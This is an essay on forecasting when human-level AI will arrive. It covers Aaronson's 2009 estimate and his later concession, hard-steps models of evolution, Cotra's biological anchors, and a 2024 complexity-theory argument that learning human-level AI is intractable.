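Aaronson and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in a 2009 video conversation, whose transcript has the unfinished title *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*. Yudkowsky expected AI to start improving itself within 10 to 100 years, probably closer to 10. When pressed for a number, Aaronson said a few thousand years seemed more reasonable. He based this on how little progress AI had made in fifty years, and recalled that people in the 1960s had thought of computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate. He then said the number was just a way of saying that "my uncertainty is in the exponent", and that it might take hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

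To be uncertain in the exponent is to be unsure how many zeros the answer has. Suppose the arrival time $T$, in years from now, lies between $a$ and $b$, and that someone spreads their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{\log t - \log a}{\log b - \log a}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 10{,}000$, there are four tenfold spans (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000), and each gets 25% of the probability. Fifteen years covers all of the first span and about 18% of the second, since $\log_{10} 1.5 \approx 0.18$, so the chance of arrival within fifteen years is about 29%. If the probability were spread evenly over the years instead, the chance would be 0.14%.

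| Earliest arrival allowed | Chance within 15 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% | 50% | 100 years |
| 10 years | 6% | 33% | 316 years |
| 100 years | 0% | 0% | 1,000 years |

All three rows describe someone who is very unsure, and all run to 10,000 years, so the differences between them come entirely from the earliest date allowed. Aaronson's guess of "hundreds" to "tens of thousands" of years puts him in the bottom row, which rules out the whole of the 21st century. Not knowing the order of magnitude doesn't justify such a strong claim about the near future. Excluding an answer in the tens of years requires a separate reason.

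The 29% figure depends on a one-year minimum, which is also arbitrary. Lowering the minimum to about five weeks raises the chance to 44%. In 2009, no laboratory had anything close to human-level AI, so ten years was probably a fairer minimum. That gives 6%, which is still much higher than the risks people insure their houses against.

Yudkowsky offered another way to use a logarithmic prior, which was to expect the remaining wait to be about as long as the wait so far. This works if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole wait. After $e$ years of waiting, the chance of arrival within another $r$ years is then

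$$P = \frac{r}{e + r}$$

Researchers founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so in 2009 $e$ was 53. The formula gives an even chance of AI within another 53 years, a 22% chance within 15 years, and less than a 3% chance of a wait of more than 2,000 years. Aaronson answered that he didn't literally mean to treat all exponents as equally likely. Yudkowsky himself saw a weakness in the rule: it would still predict a wait of many decades two days before AI arrived.

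He then suggested that AI felt very hard to Aaronson, so when someone asked him for a number of years, he picked one that sounded equally impressive rather than estimating the time. Aaronson said this was "basically correct", and that he had supplied a number as a game.

Aaronson came closer to a testable prediction in the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his post about the conversation. A reader asked what human intelligence could do that computers couldn't, and probably wouldn't within twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment". He was partly joking, but the twenty years ended in 2029, and language models could write blog comments years before that.

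### Shermer and the prophets

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, also thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, partly because he distrusted forecasters and partly because scientists couldn't yet explain how a roundworm "thinks". *In the Year 9595*, his January 2012 article in Scientific American, describes a New York conference where hundreds of people had gathered to hear about progress towards what Kurzweil had forecast for 2045. Shermer becomes suspicious whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in history to happen within the prophet's own lifetime, and he wanted, for once, to hear someone predict it for the year 7510.

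The suspicion is reasonable, because forecasts of immortality from people who want to live forever are poor evidence that it is coming. But discounting a forecast of 2045 doesn't support any other date, so Shermer needed another reason to say centuries.

He also appealed to the Copernican principle, that people alive today aren't special. Yudkowsky's rule is one way to put numbers on that idea. In 2012, it gave a 47% chance that AI would arrive within fifty years if you counted from 1956, and an 11% chance if you counted from Galileo, about four hundred years before 2012. Neither chance is negligible, and the principle doesn't determine which starting point to use.

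Shermer's standard for success makes his forecast harder to check than Aaronson's. He asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, knew that it had won and felt proud. Even if a machine could do every kind of cognitive work, people might still not know whether it had that kind of awareness or feeling.

### What Aaronson concedes

In December 2023, people who were worried about AI risk ridiculed Aaronson on Twitter for the 2009 conversation. He responded in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to transform civilisation within a decade or so.

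Aaronson still defends much of his earlier reasoning. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key, but the advances came from making neural networks larger. Most AI experts failed to predict this, as did nearly everyone else. Kurzweil came closest, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson couldn't believe he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he could have used to predict what happened. When the evidence arrived, around the time of the pandemic, he changed his mind and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

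Some of the comments support him. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory reasonably well, and that it suggested no method could achieve such progress in the foreseeable future. New methods might have taken a hundred years or a thousand. In the terms of the earlier calculation, $s$ was low, because the people best placed to see a route saw none about a decade before it became obvious. Their failure to see one therefore gave everyone else very little information.

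One of Aaronson's recollections counts against his guess, though. In 2014 it occurred to him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the Internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and assumed they had a good reason.

When Aaronson said that human-level AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, he thought he was being as uncertain as anyone could be. The main lesson he draws is that he was demanding evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would carry on as before. He thinks most of the world made the same mistake about COVID-19 in early 2020. The equivalent in the table above is setting the earliest arrival at a hundred years without giving a reason.

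Mark Srednicki did not think Aaronson had anything to retract. He commented that radical uncertainty was still the correct position and that he saw no sign of human-level AI being close. His test was whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. This test is hard to run on today's models because their training data almost certainly includes the proof.

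Aaronson left out one success he could have claimed. In 2009 he expected AI to come from a large, visible effort with many intermediate stages, not from nine people doing mathematics in a basement. Companies built language models one version after another, and anyone could watch them improve.

### A wrong forecast and a failure to prepare

By 2026 Aaronson had moved much further. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written that September, he says that the Singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed" (Aaronson, 2026). He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. He was responding to an announcement that OpenAI had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, in a version that allows an external force on the fluid. People still dispute how much of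 the credit belongs to human mathematicians. The full post, in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, also lists a recent AI-assisted proof of a conjecture he had helped popularise in 2007, the year before he guessed millennia.

Aaronson imagines sending the news of those weeks back twenty years and asks whether his younger self would have called it the start of a Singularity. He says yes, and adds that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. *Singulari-ya* (Alvy, 2026) quotes him, in Spanish, as saying in late November that the past week looked and felt much as he had always imagined the beginning would. This test is a good guard against changing the criteria after the fact. But Aaronson's work is mathematical, and mathematics is among the things AI does best, so someone in another line of work, such as a plumber, might answer differently.

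People still disagree about whether AGI exists, so the 2008 guess can't yet be judged true or false. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that superintelligence has arrived, because a machine can be more powerful than people without beating them at everything. It also reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still place AGI in the future. If the strictest definition of AGI requires a machine that can do plumbing, and no machine can until 2150, "centuries" will have been only slightly too long, though "millennia" would still be far off.

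Failing to prepare is a separate mistake, and we can judge it without waiting for AGI. Someone who gave AI a 6% chance of arriving within fifteen years would have expected it not to arrive, but would still have had a good reason to prepare. Hanson made roughly this point in 2008 in *Aaronson on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that what mattered was not being caught unawares, and that academics could reduce their ignorance by studying the subject if they stopped finding it silly. Aaronson recalls in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that he and most of his colleagues did consider such worries "comically premature".

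Aaronson's argument at the time was better than that phrase suggests. He asked one reader how anyone could know what preparations to make if AI was centuries off, or whether they would do more harm than good. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that nobody knew it was centuries off, and that people might get only one chance to do it properly. Nesov was right about the timing, but his reply doesn't show that work begun in 2008 would have helped. Hanson wanted people to prepare for brain emulation, which he expected within about half a century, while Yudkowsky was preparing for AI to come from a key insight, which nobody found.

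## Evolution as a measure of how long intelligence takes

Aaronson's passing remark about repeating a billion years of evolution suggests a better argument for long timelines than his own impression of the field. Evolution is the only process that everyone agrees has produced general intelligence. It took about 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to people, through trial and error in animals all over the planet. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let engineers skip that trial and error. Designing a mind from scratch may therefore require a search of similar size, and a few decades of laboratory work would be a negligible part of it.

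This argument is about engineered and learned systems. Whole brain emulation escapes it, because an emulation copies what evolution found.

Others have used the same history to argue the opposite. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, will probably manage it before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found a gap in that reasoning that also affects the pessimistic argument. The gap is easier to see if we separate the years evolution took, the amount of searching it did, and the luck it may have needed.

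### Elapsed time

The number of years evolution took to produce intelligence is a poor guide to how long engineers will take. More than a hundred million years passed between the first animals and the first flying insects, but engineers went from George Cayley's fixed-wing aircraft designs to the Wright brothers' airplane in about a century. A computer can also simulate a generation in a fraction of a second.

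Elapsed time would matter if candidate minds had to be tested in the physical world. Shulman and Bostrom consider evolving AI in robot bodies, which would remove the need to simulate an environment. The robots would have to evolve in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. Nobody has to develop AI this way, though, and the learned systems of the 2020s got most of their abilities from text.

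### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to think that the time evolution took to produce people might not show how difficult intelligence is to evolve. He compared three lengths of time. Evolution took $t_e$, about 5 billion years in his round figures, to produce people. The Sun would keep the Earth habitable for $\tau_0$, which he put at 10 billion years. Evolution would need an average time $\bar t$ to produce intelligent observers if nothing cut it short. Biologists had no way to calculate $\bar t$, so Carter allowed for every order of magnitude.

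If $\bar t$ were far shorter than $\tau_0$, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If $\bar t$ were about equal to $\tau_0$, a biological quantity would happen to match an astronomical one, which Carter thought an unlikely coincidence. He concluded that $\bar t$ was far longer than $\tau_0$, so on almost every planet the star dies before observers evolve. The rare planets that produce observers must do so before their star dies, and probably fairly late, as happened on Earth.

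Carter explained the long wait by hard steps, which are transitions so improbable that the expected wait for one exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls such a step "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in a fixed order, and that step $i$ has a small constant chance $\lambda_i$ of happening in any year once the previous step is complete. The chance of finishing all of them by time $t$ is roughly

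$$P(T \le t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

Now consider only the planets that finish before $\tau_0$. The share of them that had already finished by time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t \mid T \le \tau_0) \approx \left(\frac{t}{\tau_0}\right)^n$$

The $\lambda$s cancel, so the time at which a lucky planet succeeds depends on the number of hard steps but hardly at all on their difficulty.

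Hanson illustrates this with an example in which people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. With no time limit, the three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Those who succeed spend about a quarter or a third of an hour on each of the three, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time for the others. If one of these locks took a million years on average, the people who succeeded would still have opened it in about the same time.

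Evolution may normally need about 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to intelligence, or Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky that it happened in that time. The possibility of luck is a much more serious argument for long timelines than the elapsed time is, because it puts no upper limit on how hard intelligence is to produce.

The formula limits the number of hard steps. Carter thought Earth was only halfway through its habitable life. Later models of the Sun and the climate give it about another billion years, so most of that life has already passed.

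| Hard steps | Chance of finishing by 5 billion years out of 10 | Chance of finishing by 4.4 billion years out of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% |

Carter could accept only one or two hard steps with the older figures. The newer ones make five or even seven believable, but not hundreds. The small improvements in the brain over the last few hundred million years can't all have been lucky, because people would then almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of the habitable period.

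### Were the steps hard at all?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues complain that Earth scientists and biologists have mostly left this subject to astrophysicists, economists and futurists. They list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are fairly evenly spaced, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Carter's model predicts this even spacing, with gaps of about 0.9 billion years for five hard steps in 5.5 billion years.

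Despite this agreement, Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he couldn't think of any reason it would then have arrived so late. They suggest that it was delayed by the environment. Animals that breathe oxygen can't evolve until the atmosphere contains enough of it, and microbes needed a very long time to produce that much. If each major transition had to wait for the planet to become suitable, evolution may have completed it fairly quickly after that. People would then have appeared late because the Earth became suitable for them late.

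A transition that appears to have happened only once need not have been improbable, either, because several lineages may have made it and all but one died out. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to rule this out in 1986 by considering only traits that depend on many genes, which they thought were unlikely to vanish without leaving traces in later species. Mills and colleagues describe an alternative to hard steps that geologists can test, but don't claim to have disproved hard steps. Still, Carter's argument works by elimination, so another plausible reason for the delay is enough to weaken it considerably.

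For AI, it also matters where in evolution any hard steps came, because engineers don't have to repeat steps such as photosynthesis. If life begins on only one planet in a trillion, alien civilisations will be rare, but AI will be no harder to build.

Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was the origin of people. In Carter's model, the other four fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. The chance that any fell within the 600 million years since nervous systems appeared is about 44%. So there were probably very few hard steps between the first neurons and people, and at most one since the split from chimpanzees. But even one hard step is enough to prevent us from putting a limit on how difficult AI could be.

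### What crows and octopuses add

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the optimistic argument overlooks an observation selection effect. They imagine two possibilities. In one, brains improve along a smooth path and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ does. In either case, everyone who evolves and asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Moravec and Chalmers therefore can't infer from human existence alone that intelligence was easy to evolve.

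Philosophers disagree about whether existence is uninformative here. Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creating ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence already favoured tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number and leaves the odds even.

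Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more observers if it evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that such a person should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not extremely hard, even if the biological evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. Someone who accepts the assumption must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave this any probability above zero.

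With the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, one has to look at the evolutionary record for traits that evolved more than once. The observation selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't guarantee anything about octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Since evolution produced this level of intelligence several times from simple beginnings, doing so probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

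Shulman's slides, hosted by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, give three interpretations of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people, or the wormlike common ancestor may already have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes illustrate the third possibility. They evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

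Human-level intelligence could be easy to evolve from a crow's even though no other animal has it. People have wiped out many species and taken over the niche for clever tool users, so the first species to reach that level might well be the only one. The animal evidence therefore rules out some ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and should raise one's confidence in AI somewhat, which is about what Shulman and Bostrom claim. The chimpanzee calculation is also somewhat encouraging for engineers, because the 6 million years of evolution that separate a chimpanzee's brain from ours can't have included a long series of extremely improbable steps.

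### Counting evolution's computation

If evolution wasn't very lucky, we can try to estimate how much searching it did and when computers could do as much. Cotra made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate is one of six "anchors", biological comparisons she used to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system.

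Her evolution anchor multiplies how long animals have had neurons by how much computing their nervous systems did each second. Animals separated from other complex life about 600 million years ago. This is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, which Cotra rounds to $10^{16}$. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she treats all of them as nematodes, small worms of which about $10^{21}$ are alive at any moment. The best-studied nematode has around 7,500 synapses, and she assumes about 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm. The total is

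$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s per animal} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Leaving people out makes little difference. Seven billion human brains at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each perform $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second in total, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and the human population has only been in the billions very recently.

The result is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom had instead counted neurons, mostly in insects, and estimated that there were $10^{25}$. Simulating them over a billion years of evolution with a very simple neuron model, which takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, would require $3 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure. The most detailed models they mention would raise the total by a further factor of $10^6$ to $10^7$.

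Both totals also assume that simulating one Earth would be enough. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, a programmer repeating the process blindly should expect to simulate a million planets, which raises $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI, as people often call it, only if evolution on Earth wasn't lucky.

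### From $10^{41}$ FLOP to a date

Suppose the largest training run uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and that the largest run grows fivefold every year. Both are round assumptions. The evolution anchor is $10^{41} / (5 \times 10^{26}) = 2 \times 10^{14}$ times bigger, so the time needed to reach it is

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln 5} \approx 20 \text{ years}$$

If training runs stopped growing instead, matching evolution would take 200 trillion of them, or 20 trillion years at ten runs a year. That is well over a thousand times the age of the universe. Someone could use the same anchor to argue that AGI will arrive in the 2040s or that it will never arrive.

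Twenty years is too optimistic because nobody could pay for that much growth. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, which is a factor of 256 over twenty years. Higher spending would have to supply the rest, raising the cost of a run from \$1 billion today to about $8 \times 10^{20}$ dollars, several million times what the world economy produces in a year. Cotra capped spending at 1% of American GDP, about \$200 billion at the time, and fivefold annual growth would hit that cap after about four years. If computation then got cheaper at her rate and the economy grew 3% a year, the remaining growth would take roughly another 85 years.

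The figure of 200 trillion runs is no better as a forecast, because researchers keep what worked and change the method instead of repeating the same run. The resources needed to reach any given ability therefore fall over time.

An error in the anchor affects the two calculations very differently. If the true figure is $10^{46}$ instead of $10^{41}$, the constant-scale answer grows by a factor of 100,000, while the fivefold-growth answer rises by only seven years. Assumptions about growth therefore matter far more than assumptions about nematodes. Both calculations also assume that AGI needs as much search as evolution did, and that a search of that size would succeed. A 2024 argument from complexity theory contradicts the second assumption.

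### Goals, gradients and atoms

Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and selection often worked against bigger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Much of natural selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid such waste fairly easily, but they can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude, 10 or 25. A reduction of 15 would bring $10^{41}$ down to $10^{26}$, about the size of the largest training runs.

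Gradients give designers a further advantage over evolution. Measuring how each of a network's 100 billion weights affects its errors, by changing one weight at a time, would take 100 billion runs of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing a gradient, finds all of these effects with about as much computation as three runs. The advantage over evolution is smaller than this, because a population tests many mutations at once. But a gradient shows which way to adjust every weight, while an animal's early death doesn't show which of its genes were at fault.

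The advantage is greatest when feedback comes quickly. A language model learns after each word whether it predicted the right one. If AGI requires an ability whose value becomes clear only after months, such as learning a new profession, each lesson takes months of simulated experience. Cotra allowed for this with a group of anchors based on neural networks of roughly the brain's capacity. Her median for training such a network is $10^{31}$ FLOP if feedback takes about half a minute, and $10^{38}$ if it takes a year. So even with gradients, slow feedback could bring the compute required within a factor of a thousand of evolution's.

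*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's total is far too low because it includes only neurons. Within one lifetime, it makes sense to treat the brain as the part that learns. In evolution, however, DNA is what improves, and a worm's thoughts, like its gut and the surrounding soil, matter only insofar as they affect its survival. The essay therefore holds that repeating evolution would require simulating whole organisms and their environment atom by atom. It arrives at $10^{70}$ calculations, although the quantities it lists multiply to about $10^{60}$. Either amount would be infeasible. The essay doesn't conclude that AGI is impossible, since engineers have working brains to learn from.

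The objection is right about what evolution computed, but training an AI doesn't require reproducing the natural environment. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than one that imitates nature. Even a crude environment would add computation, though. A nematode's nervous system needs so little that a very simple simulated world, at a million FLOP per second for each worm, would take a hundred times as much computation as the worm and would raise the anchor to $10^{43}$ FLOP. Language models largely avoid this extra computation, because people have already interacted with the world and written down what they found.

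Yudkowsky rejects biological anchors altogether. In a 2021 dialogue, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody forecasts AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that this is less obvious only because we understand it less. He cited Moravec, who in 1988 used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computing power reached the level Moravec expected roughly on time, without producing human-level AI.

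Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought somebody would probably find a method that used computation in a way her model didn't anticipate. His objection to her model is stronger than his conclusion that AI would come sooner, because an unknown method might need more computation than the known ones, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had allowed for.

### What Cotra got right and wrong

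Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. She didn't consider it the most informative anchor and said she had spent less time on it than on any of the others, but she thought it very likely that this much computation would be enough for transformative AI, even with the methods of 2020. In her model, the anchor alone gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by around 2090, about four decades after her median with all the anchors combined.

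The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks Cotra was right about the most surprising part, that AI would improve fairly predictably as companies spent more on computation. She was also close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her model had efficiency improving by about 30% a year. Alexander cites a figure of 200% a year for recent years, from the research group Epoch, which means efficiency tripled annually. Over six years, improving by 30% a year makes each FLOP about 5 times as useful, while tripling every year makes it more than 700 times as useful.

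Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected researchers to find it harder to improve at a broad task than at a narrow benchmark. The adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but 16 months was already too long, since if efficiency triples every year, the computation needed halves about every seven and a half months. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already made the simple improvements.

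Epoch estimates that raw computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, the earlier calculation gives 26 years to reach the evolution anchor instead of 20. With better algorithms included, effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, which shortens the time to 14 years. John Crox checked a later version of Cotra's model against the same data and found that its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

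This result supports the model's structure but counts against its forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. Cotra had warned that, of the main inputs, she had studied algorithmic progress least. Alexander treats the failure as one bad number in an otherwise sound calculation. That seems a little generous, because making a forecast of this kind is mostly a matter of choosing such numbers, and because until AGI arrives, agreement with 2030 shows only that the model matches other forecasts.

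The six anchors are harder to score. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP between birth and the age of 32. A training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is 500 times larger and hasn't clearly produced AGI, so matching a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods available. The largest anchor, evolution's computation, would cost many times the world's income to match, so AI in 2026 learned everything it can do with a tiny fraction of that computation. This includes some of the quick learning that Cotra thought might require a search as large as evolution's. In 2020 she noted that no model could pick up a complex new game within several minutes. GPT-6 Astra now does fairly well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but these games are simple, and learning a profession from a few years' experience, as people do, is much harder.

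## The 2024 claim that learning human-level AI is computationally intractable

The evolution anchor gives a huge but finite estimate of the computation needed to produce intelligence, and anyone who uses it assumes that a search of that size would succeed. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. The six researchers, from cognitive science, computer science and philosophy, claim to prove mathematically that nobody can create human-like or human-level AI by machine learning with a realistic amount of time and data. They give no date for AGI, but their argument is probably the most extreme case for a long timeline in the peer-reviewed literature. It concerns learned systems, whereas Hanson's respondents were mostly judging older methods.

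### What "intractable" means

In complexity theory, a problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial in its size, $n$. Suppose one program needs $n^3$ steps and another needs $2^n$, and both run on a computer that does $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers. The first program finishes almost instantly even when $n$ is in the hundreds. The second takes about a second when $n$ is 60, about 40,000 years when $n$ is 100, and about $5 \times 10^{34}$ years when $n$ is 200.

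Faster computers barely help the second program. A machine a thousand times faster raises the largest $n$ the program can handle in a given time by only ten, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. Twenty years of fivefold annual growth in computing, enough to bring training runs up to the evolution anchor, would raise it by about 46. If learning to behave like a person takes this much computation, the growth in computing behind Cotra's forecast hardly matters.

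The proof relies on a class of problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives sudoku as an example, since a finished grid is quick to check but filling one in seems to require trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists generally treat NP-hard problems as intractable, though nobody has proved that they are. Proving it would settle P versus NP, the question Aaronson compared to human-level AI.

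### The task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI on examples of what people do. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program of length at most $K$ whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than a random guess would be.

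In symbols, a situation is a string of $n$ bits. There are $m$ possible behaviours, and people might show $h$ of them in any given situation. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a program $A$, given a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, responds in one of those $h$ ways. Ingenia succeeds if, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, she finds a program for which

$$p_A \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

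The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large.

Suppose $n$ is 100, $d$ is 2, and people might respond to any situation in 5 of 1,024 possible ways. A random guess is then human-like 0.488% of the time, and Ingenia's program needs to reach 0.498%. Her training method is also allowed to fail to produce such a program 9,999 times out of 10,000.

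They make the task easier in other ways too. Their imagined engineer has data without errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a program that does what she wants exists and runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding it. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

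### The Ingenia theorem

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples of questions $x$ paired with yes-or-no answers $y$, a size limit $k$, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the limit answers every question correctly, or no program within the limit does better than

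$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks extremely fast. With $c = 1/2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, it is about $10^{-30}$, while $1/n^2$ is still $10^{-8}$. You have to work out which case you are in. One would expect it to be easy to tell perfection from guesswork, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

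Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She gives the method the examples as if they were human data, with each question as a situation and each answer as a behaviour. She sets $K = k$. There are two possible answers, so chance is 50%.
2. The method returns a program, which she tests on fresh examples.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the program with the best score.
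4. If the best program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

If a perfect program exists, her method must sometimes find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program within the limit beats chance noticeably, so the method can't find one that does. With a one-in-10,000 success rate, about 46,000 runs give her a 99% chance of at least one success, and a few billion test examples per run are enough to detect an advantage of one in 10,000. Those numbers are large, but they grow only polynomially with $n$. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and therefore for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

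This conclusion depends on an unproven assumption. Ingenia's procedure uses random samples and occasionally gives a wrong answer, so the proof must assume that even randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem quickly. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe it, but nobody is close to proving it. In June 2026, a writer on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) did not expect to live to see people or machines settle P versus NP, despite recent mathematical proofs by AI.

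A more practical difficulty is that NP-hardness doesn't determine how many steps a problem of a given size takes. A running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps also outgrows every polynomial, yet at $n = 100$ it is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, which the computer in the earlier example would finish in a fraction of a second. To conclude "not for decades" from the theorem, we also need to know how fast the number of steps grows and how large $n$ is for a human situation.

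### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI created in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. Building the parts separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could both model the parts and join them quickly, they would have a fast way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out.

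The researchers call present systems "decoys". Companies produced these systems in a limited time, so they either used a fast procedure or stopped a slow one early. If the theorem applies, neither approach can have solved AI-by-Learning. The systems must then differ greatly from people, however convincing they seem in conversation, and careful tests should reveal this. The researchers worry most that psychologists will study decoys in place of people and draw false conclusions about the mind. They still think cognition can be understood as computation, and want scientists to use computer science to work out which theories of the mind are possible instead of trying to build a mind.

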